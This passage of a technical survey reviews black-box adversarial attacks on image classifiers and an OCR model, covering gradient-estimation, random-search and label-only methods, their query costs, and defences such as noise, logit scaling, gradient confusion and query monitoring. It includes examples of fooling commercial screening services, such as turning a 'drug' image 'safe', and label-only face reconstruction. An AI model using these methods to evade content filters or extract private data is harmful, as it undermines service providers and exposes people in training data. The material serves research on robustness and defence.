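Bhagoji and colleagues also used central differences, but estimated the whole gradient before each step of FGSM or its iterative version. On MNIST, a single step took 1,568 queries and fooled their main network on 92.9% of the digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Forty steps took 62,720 queries and fooled it every time. On CIFAR-10, ten steps took 61,440 queries and also succeeded every time.

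These results depended on the choice of loss. With the usual loss $-\log p_y$, the single-step attack on MNIST succeeded only 51.6% of the time. If two classes compete, the slope of $-\log p_y$ is the slope of the difference between their logits multiplied by $1 - p_y$. A network that gives the correct class a score of 0.9999 therefore shrinks the slope ten thousandfold, and changing a single pixel may leave the returned number unchanged. Bhagoji and colleagues got better results with $\log p_{y'} - \log p_y$, where $y'$ is the runner-up class. This equals the difference between the two logits, because log-scores differ from logits by a constant that cancels.

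To save queries, they measured slopes for groups of pixels instead of single ones. The simplest method divides the pixels into random groups of eight, shifts the pixels in each group together, and assigns the group's average slope to each of them. In a single step on MNIST, this took 196 queries and succeeded 61.5% of the time. Over 40 steps, it took about 8,000 queries and succeeded 98.4% of the time, so the coarse estimates did little harm when later steps could correct earlier errors. SPSA with the same number of queries succeeded 96.7% of the time but changed the images more.

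A more selective method uses principal component analysis to find the patterns along which a collection of example images varies most, then measures slopes only along those patterns. With 100 patterns, a single-step attack on MNIST needed 200 queries and succeeded 88.1% of the time. Unlike random grouping, this method requires the attacker to have images that resemble the training data.

Bhagoji and colleagues then tried random grouping on two of Clarifai's commercial image-screening models. One returned scores for the categories safe, suggestive, explicit, drug and gore. It gave a photograph of drugs on a table a score of 0.99 for "drug". After 192 queries, they had an altered version that scored 0.96 for "safe", although people could still recognise the scene. The test shows that the attack can work through a public interface, but they gave no success rate. They also allowed each pixel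 to change by 32 out of 255, about two and a half times the limit in most of the ImageNet tests below.

### NES, and services that return only the top scores

In ZOO and the grouping attack, each query measures the slope for one pixel value or one group. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used the paired Gaussian estimate (NES), which changes all pixels at once. They made each estimate from 50 queries, then took a PGD step using the signs of the result. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 photographs, chose a random target class for each, and limited the change in each pixel value to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

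They reported that their attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. This is hard to confirm, because ZOO keeps looking for the smallest change after its first success, while their attack stops as soon as it has an example within the limit. Even so, at Clarifai's minimum price at the time of \$2.40 per 1,000 queries, a median NES attack would have cost about \$28, and a ZOO attack of 384,000 queries about \$920.

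Some services return scores only for the top few classes. An attacker who wants a photograph of skiers to become "dog" then has nothing to measure, because "dog" is not on the list. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from the other end:

1. Begin with a photograph of a dog, so that the target class is on the list.
2. Move the picture closer to the photograph of the skiers, but only as far as "dog" stays on the list.
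3. Use NES to raise the score of "dog" again, and return to the second step until the picture is close enough to the skiers.

When only the top class and its score were available, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images with a median of 49,624 queries. A single demonstration of the attack targeted Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a list of labels that varied in length, with scores that were neither probabilities nor logits. Each pixel could change by at most 0.1. The service labelled the final picture "dog" with a score of 91%, although it still looked like the skiers. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the demonstration took around 20,000 queries.

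### SPSA as a test of defences

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used gradient estimation to test defences. They suspected that many published defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, a fault called gradient masking. A simple case is a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Rounding during compression leaves no useful derivative, so the defence's designers had tested it with examples transferred from the undefended network. The SPSA estimator needs no derivative and can treat compression and classification as a single function.

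On ImageNet, the JPEG defence kept 15% accuracy against transferred examples and 0% against SPSA. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean up images before they are classified, kept 75% against transferred examples and 10% against SPSA. A third defence also kept 75% against transferred examples, but ordinary PGD through the whole system reduced its accuracy to zero. Transfer had failed against all three because the substitute differed from the target, which is also why it fails for attackers.

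Adversarial training held up much better. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. If the network had masked its gradients, SPSA should have done better than PGD. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes the same check on another hardened network, which kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD and 64.9% against SPSA. The check used batches of 8,192 samples for 40 steps, or at least 327,680 queries for an image on which the attack still failed after the last step. Testers can make this many queries because they run the model on their own machines.

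### What an attacker can assume about the gradient

Later attacks needed fewer queries because they used prior knowledge about the gradient. *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, relied on the gradient being similar from one step to the next and between neighbouring pixels.

NES estimates each gradient from scratch. The new attack, which they called Bandits after a class of problems in which a player learns only the result of the move actually made, keeps a running guess $v$ and corrects it with two queries at a time:

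$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L(x + c(v + \delta u)) - L(x + c(v - \delta u))}{c\,\delta}\,u$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, and $c$, $\delta$ and $\eta$ are small constants. If tilting the guess $v$ towards $u$ raises the loss more than tilting it away, $v$ moves towards $u$. The attack then moves the image a short step along $v$ and starts the next round from the same $v$, so the guess still draws on earlier queries.

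The attack uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels by dividing the image into square tiles and giving each tile a single value per colour. A 50 by 50 grid of tiles has 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203. An estimate from $n$ directions has a cosine of about $A\sqrt{n/7500}$ with the true gradient, where $A$ is the cosine between the true gradient and its tiled version. This is higher than the cosine without tiling, about $\sqrt{n/268203}$, as long as $A$ exceeds 0.17, so tiling can help even when it discards most of the gradient's detail.

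They compared the attacks on 10,000 photographs with Inception-v3, allowing 10,000 queries for each. These were untargeted attacks, which explains why NES needed far fewer queries than before:

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images on which NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, running guess only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
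| Bandits, running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The last column is the fairer comparison. An attack that also succeeds on difficult images has a higher average for that reason alone, which is why the running guess seems to save nothing in the middle column.

A substitute model offers another kind of prior knowledge. Cheng and colleagues tested their tilted random directions in full attacks, with a substitute's gradient as the guide. In this role the substitute can be wrong without ruining the attack, because queries to the target correct it. They called the method P-RGF and used ResNet-152, a public network, as the substitute. The limit in their tests was on the Euclidean length of the change:

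| Attack | Inception-v3: success, mean queries | ResNet-50: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.4%, 969 |
| Bandits with tiles | 97.2%, 874 | 96.8%, 512 |
| Random directions | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 265 |
| P-RGF with tiles | 99.1%, 649 | 99.6%, 232 |

The substitute reduced the number of queries by 43% against Inception-v3 and by 61% against ResNet-50, which has the same design as the substitute. Its gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and matched the target's less closely as the attack went on. All these networks were trained on the same public image collection. Bhagoji and colleagues pointed out that no such collection was readily available for Clarifai's screening models, so an attacker would have struggled to build a good substitute there.

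Prior knowledge made more difference against defended models. With at most 10,000 queries, SPSA beat the JPEG defence on 40% of images, NES on 47%, and P-RGF with tiles on 81%. So a defence that SPSA can break completely in a laboratory may still stop many attackers whose queries are limited.

### Estimating only the signs

When the limit on the perturbation is per pixel, FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2020), in *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, searched for the signs directly. For a vector $s$ of plus and minus ones, the slope of the loss along $s$ is $\sum_i g_i s_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. This slope is largest when every $s_i$ has the sign of $g_i$. The attack flips the signs for a block of pixels and keeps the flip if the loss rises. It starts with the entire image, then tries each half, each quarter and so on.

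Suppose the gradient is $(3, 1, -2, -1)$ and the search starts with four plus signs, where the slope is 1. Flipping all four signs gives $-1$, so the attack undoes the flip. Flipping the first half gives $-7$, so it undoes that too. Flipping the second half gives 7, the highest possible value, so three tests have found all four signs. This works well when neighbouring entries share a sign. If the signs were scattered at random, the search would have to test single pixels, and the number of queries would again grow with the size of the image.

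### The case against estimating gradients

An attacker can search for an image that the model misclassifies without using a gradient, but early attacks of this kind were not competitive. Bhagoji and colleagues reported that a 2016 search over individual pixels took 75,000 queries per image and was less successful than their own attack. They also tried a swarm method, in which many candidate images move towards the best ones found so far. It fooled the MNIST network on 84.1% of digits with 10,000 queries, a lower success rate than random grouping achieved with 8,000.

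In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) observed that PGD usually leaves most pixels at the limit of the permitted change. They therefore limited the attack to choosing $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ for each block of pixels. Their search switches the sign of the blocks where doing so raises the loss most, rechecks earlier choices, and then splits the blocks into smaller ones.

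SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is simpler still. It picks a random direction from a set of perpendicular ones, such as single pixels or wave patterns. It tries a fixed step one way, then the other, and keeps whichever lowers the score of the correct class. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ accepted steps of size $\varepsilon$ produce a change of length $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, so 400 steps of 0.2 give a length of 4. On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries.

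Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020), in *Square Attack*, used plain random search. Their attack begins with vertical stripes at the limit of the permitted change. It then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square and keeps the result if it brings the image closer to misclassification. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. They compared it with its rivals on Inception-v3, with a limit of 0.05 per pixel and 10,000 queries:

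| Attack | Failures | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits with tiles | 3.4% | 957 |
| Parsimonious attack | 1.5% | 722 |
| Sign search | 1.0% | 471 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 |

Square Attack, which uses random search, needed a median of 24 queries when it succeeded. NES uses 50 queries for its first gradient estimate, so at least half of Square Attack's successful runs finished before NES would have changed the image.

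The objection is therefore right for untargeted attacks on undefended image classifiers, but random search still relies on assumptions. Squares of uniform colour rely on neighbouring pixels being similar, as tiles do, and the stripes exploit a known weakness of networks that process images patch by patch. The benchmark gives little reason to prefer squares when an attacker has no such knowledge of the input, or has a good substitute model whose gradient can guide the search.

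### Query counts from 2017 to 2026

The query counts below come from different tests. Some are medians or means over successful attacks and others are fixed budgets, so differences of less than about a factor of two mean little. All results before 2025 are historical because they concern image classifiers of that period, and the commercial services may have changed since.

| Year | Attack | Target | Goal | Success | Queries per image | Status |
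|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ZOO | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 | History |
| 2017 | ZOO | Inception-v3 | Targeted | One image | 3.9 million | History |
| 2017 | Full central differences | CIFAR-10 network | Untargeted | 100% | 61,440 | History |
| 2017 | Grouped pixels | CIFAR-10 network | Untargeted | 99% | About 8,000 | History |
| 2017 | Grouped pixels | Clarifai | Change "drug" to "safe" | One image shown | 192 | History |
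| 2018 | NES | Inception-v3 | Targeted | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) | History |
| 2018 | NES, top score only | Inception-v3 | Targeted | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) | History |
| 2018 | NES, top scores only | Google Cloud Vision | Targeted | One image | About 20,000 (estimate) | History |
| 2018 | Bandits with tiles | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 95.4% | 1,117 (mean) | History |
| 2019 | P-RGF with tiles | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 99.1% | 649 (mean) | History |
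| 2019 | Parsimonious attack | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 98.5% | 722 (mean) | History |
| 2019 | SimBA | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 98.6% | 1,665 (mean) | History |
| 2020 | Sign search | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 99.0% | 471 (mean) | History |
| 2020 | Square Attack | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 99.7% | 197 (mean) | History |
| 2026 | Random directions | DeepSeek-OCR | Garble the text | 0 of 9 pages | At most 181 | Current |

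### Text recognition in 2026

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* that researchers still use gradient estimation to expose defences that merely hide their gradients. They apply it to DeepSeek-OCR, which transcribes images of document pages and returns neither scores nor a label from a fixed list. The model's weights are public, which makes the experiment repeatable, but they used only the text it returned.

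Since the model gives no score, the attacker computes one. If two texts $a$ and $b$ share matching passages with a total length of $M$ characters, their similarity is

$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

"Total 1000" and "Total 7000" have ten characters each and nine in common, so their similarity is 0.9. To garble a page, the attack lowers the similarity between the model's new output and its original one. To make the model write something specific, it raises the similarity between the output and the attacker's text. In both cases, the attack adjusts the image in a direction given by the paired Gaussian estimate, keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

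The signal is poor because most small changes to a page leave the text unchanged, so both queries of a pair return the same similarity. Rounding and JPEG compression, applied before the images reach the model, can also erase small changes. The random changes therefore have to be fairly large, which makes the estimated slope less accurate.

Each step used nine queries: two for each of four random directions and one to check the result. With 20 steps and one query for the original page, the maximum was 181 queries. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or less. In their pilot, none of the nine English pages reached that threshold. Attempts to replace chosen details on Chinese pages did not change the text.

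On one demonstration page outside the pilot, the altered version looked almost the same as the original, but the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated one passage many times and mixed in parts of its own instructions. The similarity fell to 0.057, just short of success. On another demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters and never included the phrase the attackers wanted.

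The estimated gradient probably did not cause these failures. The estimate becomes less accurate as the image gets larger, although the number of queries per step stays the same, as Sun and colleagues stress. A colour page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values. Even for a smooth loss, an estimate from four directions would have a cosine of about 0.001 with the true gradient, and only about 50.04% of its signs would be right. With the step size of 0.03, their optimiser moves every pixel by about 0.03 in its first step, which nearly exhausts the limit of 0.031. The first altered page is therefore close to the original plus random noise.

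Sun and colleagues planned comparisons with plain noise, blurring and compression, which would show whether the estimate contributed anything, but had not completed them. They also had not submitted the same unaltered page repeatedly to see how much the output varies by itself. Their query budget was also very small. The median targeted NES attack on Inception-v3 took more than 60 times as many queries, on a smaller image and with a score that responded to almost every change.

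## Attacks on models that return only labels or randomised answers, 2018 to 2026

A provider can make gradient estimation harder by returning only the highest-scoring label, or by altering the scores before returning them. With labels alone, two nearby images almost always get the same answer, so the estimated slope is usually zero. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface that separates images with one label, such as "cat", from all the others. An attacker can find this surface by trial and then work out which way it faces.

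The margin $S(x)$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The boundary consists of the points where $S(x) = 0$, and the gradient of $S$ is perpendicular to it. Attackers can therefore learn the gradient's direction from labels, though not its length. Attackers who recover weights from labels also begin by searching for boundary points.

### The Boundary Attack

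Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack that needed only labels, used no substitute model and worked on large image classifiers. Their Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually makes it more like the original. The starting picture is random noise in an untargeted attack and a photograph from the chosen class in a targeted one. Each step has three parts:

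1. Move the picture in a random direction while keeping it at the same distance from the original.
2. If the model still gets it wrong, move it slightly closer to the original.
3. Keep the new picture if the model is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the old one.

The attack adjusts its step length as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attack shortens them.

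On ResNet-50, the attack's final changes were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it took 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool, a white-box attack that did slightly better, used 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes through the network. The attack needs all 1.2 million queries to converge fully, but the changes become hard to see much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture looked like a tiger cat to people while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

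The Boundary Attack also got past defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the scores of a first. The defence divides all logits by a constant during training and drops the division afterwards. The logits are then so large that nearly every score is 0 or 1, and the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. FGSM therefore failed against distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack does not use the loss. It needed changes only slightly larger than usual on MNIST and about one and a half times as large as usual on CIFAR-10.

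Brendel and colleagues then attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. They found adversarial versions of their selected images, but these models were harder to fool than public ones. A few of the changes were as small as those on ImageNet, but most were 100 to 300 times as large and left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

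### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away every rejected move, although a rejection also carries information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejected moves as well. Let $\phi(x)$ be $+1$ if the model misclassifies $x$ and $-1$ if it does not. In a targeted attack, $+1$ means that the model returns the target class. From a misclassified picture, round $t$ of the attack proceeds as follows:

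1. Search the straight line between the current picture and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half of the line in which the label changes, and repeat. This ends at a point $x_t$ just on the misclassified side of the boundary. With the tolerance that Chen and colleagues chose, it takes about 26 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Draw $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one and query $x_t + \delta u_b$ for each, where $\delta$ is a small distance. Record every answer as $+1$ or $-1$. $B$ starts at 100 and grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$.
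3. Combine the answers into an estimate of the gradient's direction:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\,u_b$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $B$ answers.

4. Step from $x_t$ along $\hat g$. The first step to try is the distance to the original divided by $\sqrt t$. If the model classifies the result correctly, halve the step until it does not. Then return to the binary search.

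The last step moves the picture deeper into the misclassified region, often further from the original. The next binary search moves it back to the boundary, at a point closer to the original than before. The process settles when the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and two classes, it converges to such a point, although a closer one may exist elsewhere on the boundary. To limit the change to each pixel, the attack uses only the signs of $\hat g$, as FGSM does.

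### Why the average points along the gradient

At the boundary $S(x_t) = 0$, so for a small $\delta$

$$S(x_t + \delta u) \approx \delta\, g\cdot u$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $S$. The answer $\phi$ is therefore the sign of $g \cdot u$. Multiplying $u$ by this sign leaves it unchanged if it points into the misclassified region and reverses it if it does not, so every term in the sum has a positive component along $g$. The sideways components cancel on average, because for each direction there is an equally likely mirror image with the same component along $g$ and the opposite sideways component.

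Take the gradient $(3, -4)$, whose direction is $(0.6, -0.8)$, and four probes:

| Probe $u$ | $g \cdot u$ | Answer | Answer times $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 3 | $+1$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $-4$ | $-1$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $-1.4$ | $-1$ | $(-0.6, -0.8)$ |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 4.8 | $+1$ | $(0.8, -0.6)$ |

The average is $(0.3, -0.6)$, about 10 degrees from the true direction, although the attacker saw only four signs.

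The sign of a slope is nearly as useful here as its measured value. With $B$ directions in $d$ dimensions, and $B$ much smaller than $d$, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about $\sqrt{2B/\pi d}$, compared with $\sqrt{B/d}$ for exact slopes along the same directions. The attacker needs about 1.6 times as many directions to match that accuracy, but each takes one query instead of the two in a paired estimate. The starting point is a greater handicap, because an attack with only labels has to begin with a very different image and work back towards the original, whereas an attack with scores can begin at the original and stop at the first success.

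Subtracting $\bar\phi$ matters because the binary search stops slightly to one side of the boundary. Suppose 90 of 100 probes return $+1$. Without the correction, the sum consists mostly of those 90 random directions, which reveal little because almost any direction would have returned $+1$. The average answer is 0.8, so subtracting it changes each $+1$ to 0.2 and each $-1$ to $-1.8$. This gives much more weight to the ten probes that returned $-1$, which are the informative ones. Chen and colleagues proved that the subtraction reduces the variance once the average answer is further from zero than roughly $1/\sqrt B$.

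If the probe distance $\delta$ is too small, every probe lands on the same side of the decision boundary, and if it is too large, the boundary's curvature distorts the gradient estimate. The attack sets $\delta$ to the current point's distance from the original input, divided by the input dimension $d$.

### The cost in queries

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt Attack, which applies random gradient estimation to the distance between the original and the boundary. The table gives the median Euclidean distance from the original after a fixed number of queries, on ResNet networks:

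| Images and goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5,000 | 5.91 | 4.76 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

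On ImageNet, a distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about 6/255 per pixel value, and 0.84 to about half of 1/255. HopSkipJump thus found fairly small untargeted changes within 1,000 queries, but targeted attacks on ImageNet still needed visible changes after 20,000. Targeted attacks start from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and the search can get stuck at a poor point on the boundary.

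Attacks that use scores still need far fewer queries. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reduced the largest change to any pixel to a median of 0.057 after 1,000 queries. Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries to succeed with that change limited to 0.05, although on a different network.

HopSkipJump's figures also depend on the model accepting images at full numerical precision. At a distance of 10 from the original, the formula for $\delta$ gives probes that change a typical pixel value by about 0.0000002. Ordinary image files store values in steps of about 0.004, so a service that accepts only such files would receive 100 identical pictures. An attacker would have to use far larger probes and accept the error from curvature.

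*ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by trying both at the same distance from the original. If only one result fools the model, its direction is better. This takes fewer queries than locating the boundary exactly along each direction with a binary search.

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that averaging labels can also be used to reconstruct faces resembling those in a recognition model's training data. The attack searches the inputs of a face generator trained on public photographs. At each step it queries 32 points on a sphere around the current input and moves away from those that do not get the target person's label. When all 32 get the right label, it enlarges the sphere. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a separate classifier recognised the intended person in 76% of the reconstructions, compared with 82%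 for the best attack with full access to the weights. Reconstructing each person took 10,000 to 16,000 queries.

### Averaging over a defence's own randomness

Some defences change the image or the network at random every time the model runs. A single gradient then belongs to one random version of the model, and a step along it may not work against the next version. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, overcame this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradients of many random versions:

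$$\nabla_x\, E_t[f(t(x))] = E_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $t$ is the random change that the defence makes, and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are samples of it. This is also a Monte Carlo estimate, but it averages over the defence's random choices instead of over directions in image space. Each term is an exact gradient from backpropagation, so the attacker needs every weight. The attacker must also know how the defence draws its random numbers, though not which numbers it will draw for a given query.

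Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had tested all nine against white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims.

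Averaging gradients over random choices defeated the defences that relied on randomness. One defence switched off neurons at random, and summing ten gradients at each step of the attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. Another defence resized each photograph at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced the accuracy to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

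Some defences also included steps without a useful derivative, such as rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues treated such a step as leaving the image unchanged during the backward pass. The same method cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, about as low as SPSA had.

### Adding noise to the scores

An attacker without the weights can still send the same image $k$ times and average the scores. This multiplies the number of queries by $k$, and several defences rely on that increase. Three of them add Gaussian noise, one from 2021 to the input image, one from 2022 to the logits and one from 2024 to the output of an inner layer.

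Gradient estimation is sensitive to such noise because it depends on small differences between scores. If two scores differ by 0.001 and each carries noise of 0.01, the attacker needs about 200 pairs of queries just to reduce the noise to the size of the difference. Noise also affects random search, which sometimes keeps a useless change because the noise made it look like an improvement.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested all three against their own defence on a CIFAR-10 network. An attack could change each pixel by at most 0.05. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the confidence a model reports and how often it is right. The last four columns give the success of Square Attack when it averages 1, 10, 25 or 100 answers at each step.

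| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Calibration error | NES | Square, 1 | Square, 10 | Square, 25 | Square, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.027 | 99.5% | 100% | | | |
| Input noise | 3.4 | 0.045 | 88.4% | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Logit noise | 0.4 | 0.026 | 87.4% | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Inner-layer noise | 0.6 | 0.027 | 84.9% | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
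| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 0.040 | 79.4% | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 0.045 | 73.0% | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

All three kinds of noise gave moderate protection against Square Attack until the attacker averaged 25 answers per step, which restored a success rate of at least 85%. Averaging more answers did not help, probably because each attack had a limited number of queries, so more repeats left fewer steps. NES succeeded on at least 85% of images even without repeating queries. It already averages over many directions, which also averages out the noise.

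### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed multiplying all the logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for every query. Since

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

the order of the classes stays the same, and so does the accuracy. The confidence changes a great deal. For two classes whose logits differ by 2, the true score of the winner is 0.88. With $m = 0.5$ the service returns 0.73, and with $m = 10$ it returns practically 1. An attacker who compares two answers mostly sees the difference between two values of $m$.

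The defence reduced the success rate of every attack in the main tests, including SignHunter, the sign search of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, which fell from 100% to about 18%. It also made calibration worse. With $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000, the calibration error was 0.0448, almost exactly the network's error rate of 4.47%, as expected if nearly every answer has a confidence of 1. About 99% of the values of $m$ in this range are above 10, so the service is in effect returning labels.

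Averaging also weakens this defence. In the main tests, which used up to 10 answers per step, the wide range limited the attack's success rate to 42.5%. With 25 answers, the rate rose to 75.7%. This increase is surprisingly steep, and the two tests used different images, but the rate stayed above 70% with 50 and 100 answers.

There may also be an attack that needs fewer queries, which Dashtbani and colleagues did not test. Scaling multiplies every gap between two logits by the same $m$, so the ratio of two gaps does not change. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 have gaps of 2 and 4 below the highest logit, and the ratio is 0.5 whatever $m$ is. An attacker who receives all the logits could try, without any averaging, to reduce this ratio to zero, at which point the two highest logits are equal. If the service returns rounded probabilities instead, large values of $m$ would destroy much of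 this information.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even when the defence uses no randomness. AAA, a defence from 2022, adjusts the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls repeatedly as the true margin changes, which traps attacks in the troughs. Dashtbani and colleagues modified Square Attack to reverse direction whenever it made no progress for ten steps. This Pendulum attack succeeded on 81.4% of images, up from 45.8%, but its successful runs took 2,946 queries on average, up from 115.

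### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also avoided randomness, so that averaging would gain the attacker nothing. For each query, their defence replaces the true scores $p$ with false scores $\tilde p$ chosen to mislead:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le 0.5$$

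Here $f$ is the gap between the two highest true scores, which an attacker wants to close, and $\tilde f$ is the same gap in the false scores. If the product is negative, an attacker who follows the false scores moves the wrong way. The defender has the weights, so it can compute the true gradient exactly. The full problem is circular because the false scores determine their own gradient, so the defence solves an approximation. It then corrects any result that would change the winning label, which preserves accuracy. These calculations add about 15% to the running time.

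Within 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, the attacks succeeded as follows, with a limit of 0.05 per pixel:

| Attack | No defence | Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | AAA | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |

Gradient confusion was less convincing on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, where Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against it and on 26.7% against AAA. It also distorted the scores more than any rival defence. The average distance between true and reported scores was 0.58, equivalent to reporting 0.61 and 0.39 when the true scores are 0.90 and 0.10. That average exceeds the limit of 0.5, presumably because of the adjustments after the optimisation. Javeri and colleagues did not report the calibration error.

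The measured angles don't fully explain the protection. The false direction differed from the true one by 25 to 28 degrees on average on ten CIFAR-10 images, and by averages of 24.5 to 84.4 degrees on ten ImageNet photographs. These averages are all below 90 degrees, so the false direction still led the attacker forwards. At 28 degrees, a small step makes 88% as much progress as it would in the true direction. The theorem about gradient estimation predicts a slowdown when the product of the two gradients is negative, but average angles below 90 degrees don't indicate a negative product. A second theorem, about random search, implies that at 28 degrees the false scores give the wrong result for about 16% of very small random changes.

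The tests against an informed attacker were weak because neither attack was designed to defeat gradient confusion. On ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 24.0% of images with averaging and on 30.1% with the Pendulum method, both below the 33.8% that the ordinary version had achieved with a per-pixel limit. Averaging cannot help when the same query always gets the same answer, and Pendulum was designed to defeat AAA. The comparison with logit scaling is also not fully independent, because the two papers share an author.

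Logit scaling and gradient confusion both leave the winning label unchanged, so HopSkipJump, which uses only that label, works as well against them as against an undefended model. At best, these defences force an attacker to switch from scores to labels, which requires more queries.

### Watching for similar queries

A provider can also look for the attack in the queries, because every query attack sends long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Chen and colleagues noted that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Such a monitoring system stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and compares every new query with the stored ones. After too many close matches, it refuses to answer or blocks the account. Unlike the changes to scores, monitoring can work against attackers who use only labels.

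Simply limiting the query rate gives much less protection. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, enough for a HopSkipJump attack of 20,000 queries in about 11 minutes. Even the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would have taken about 11 hours.

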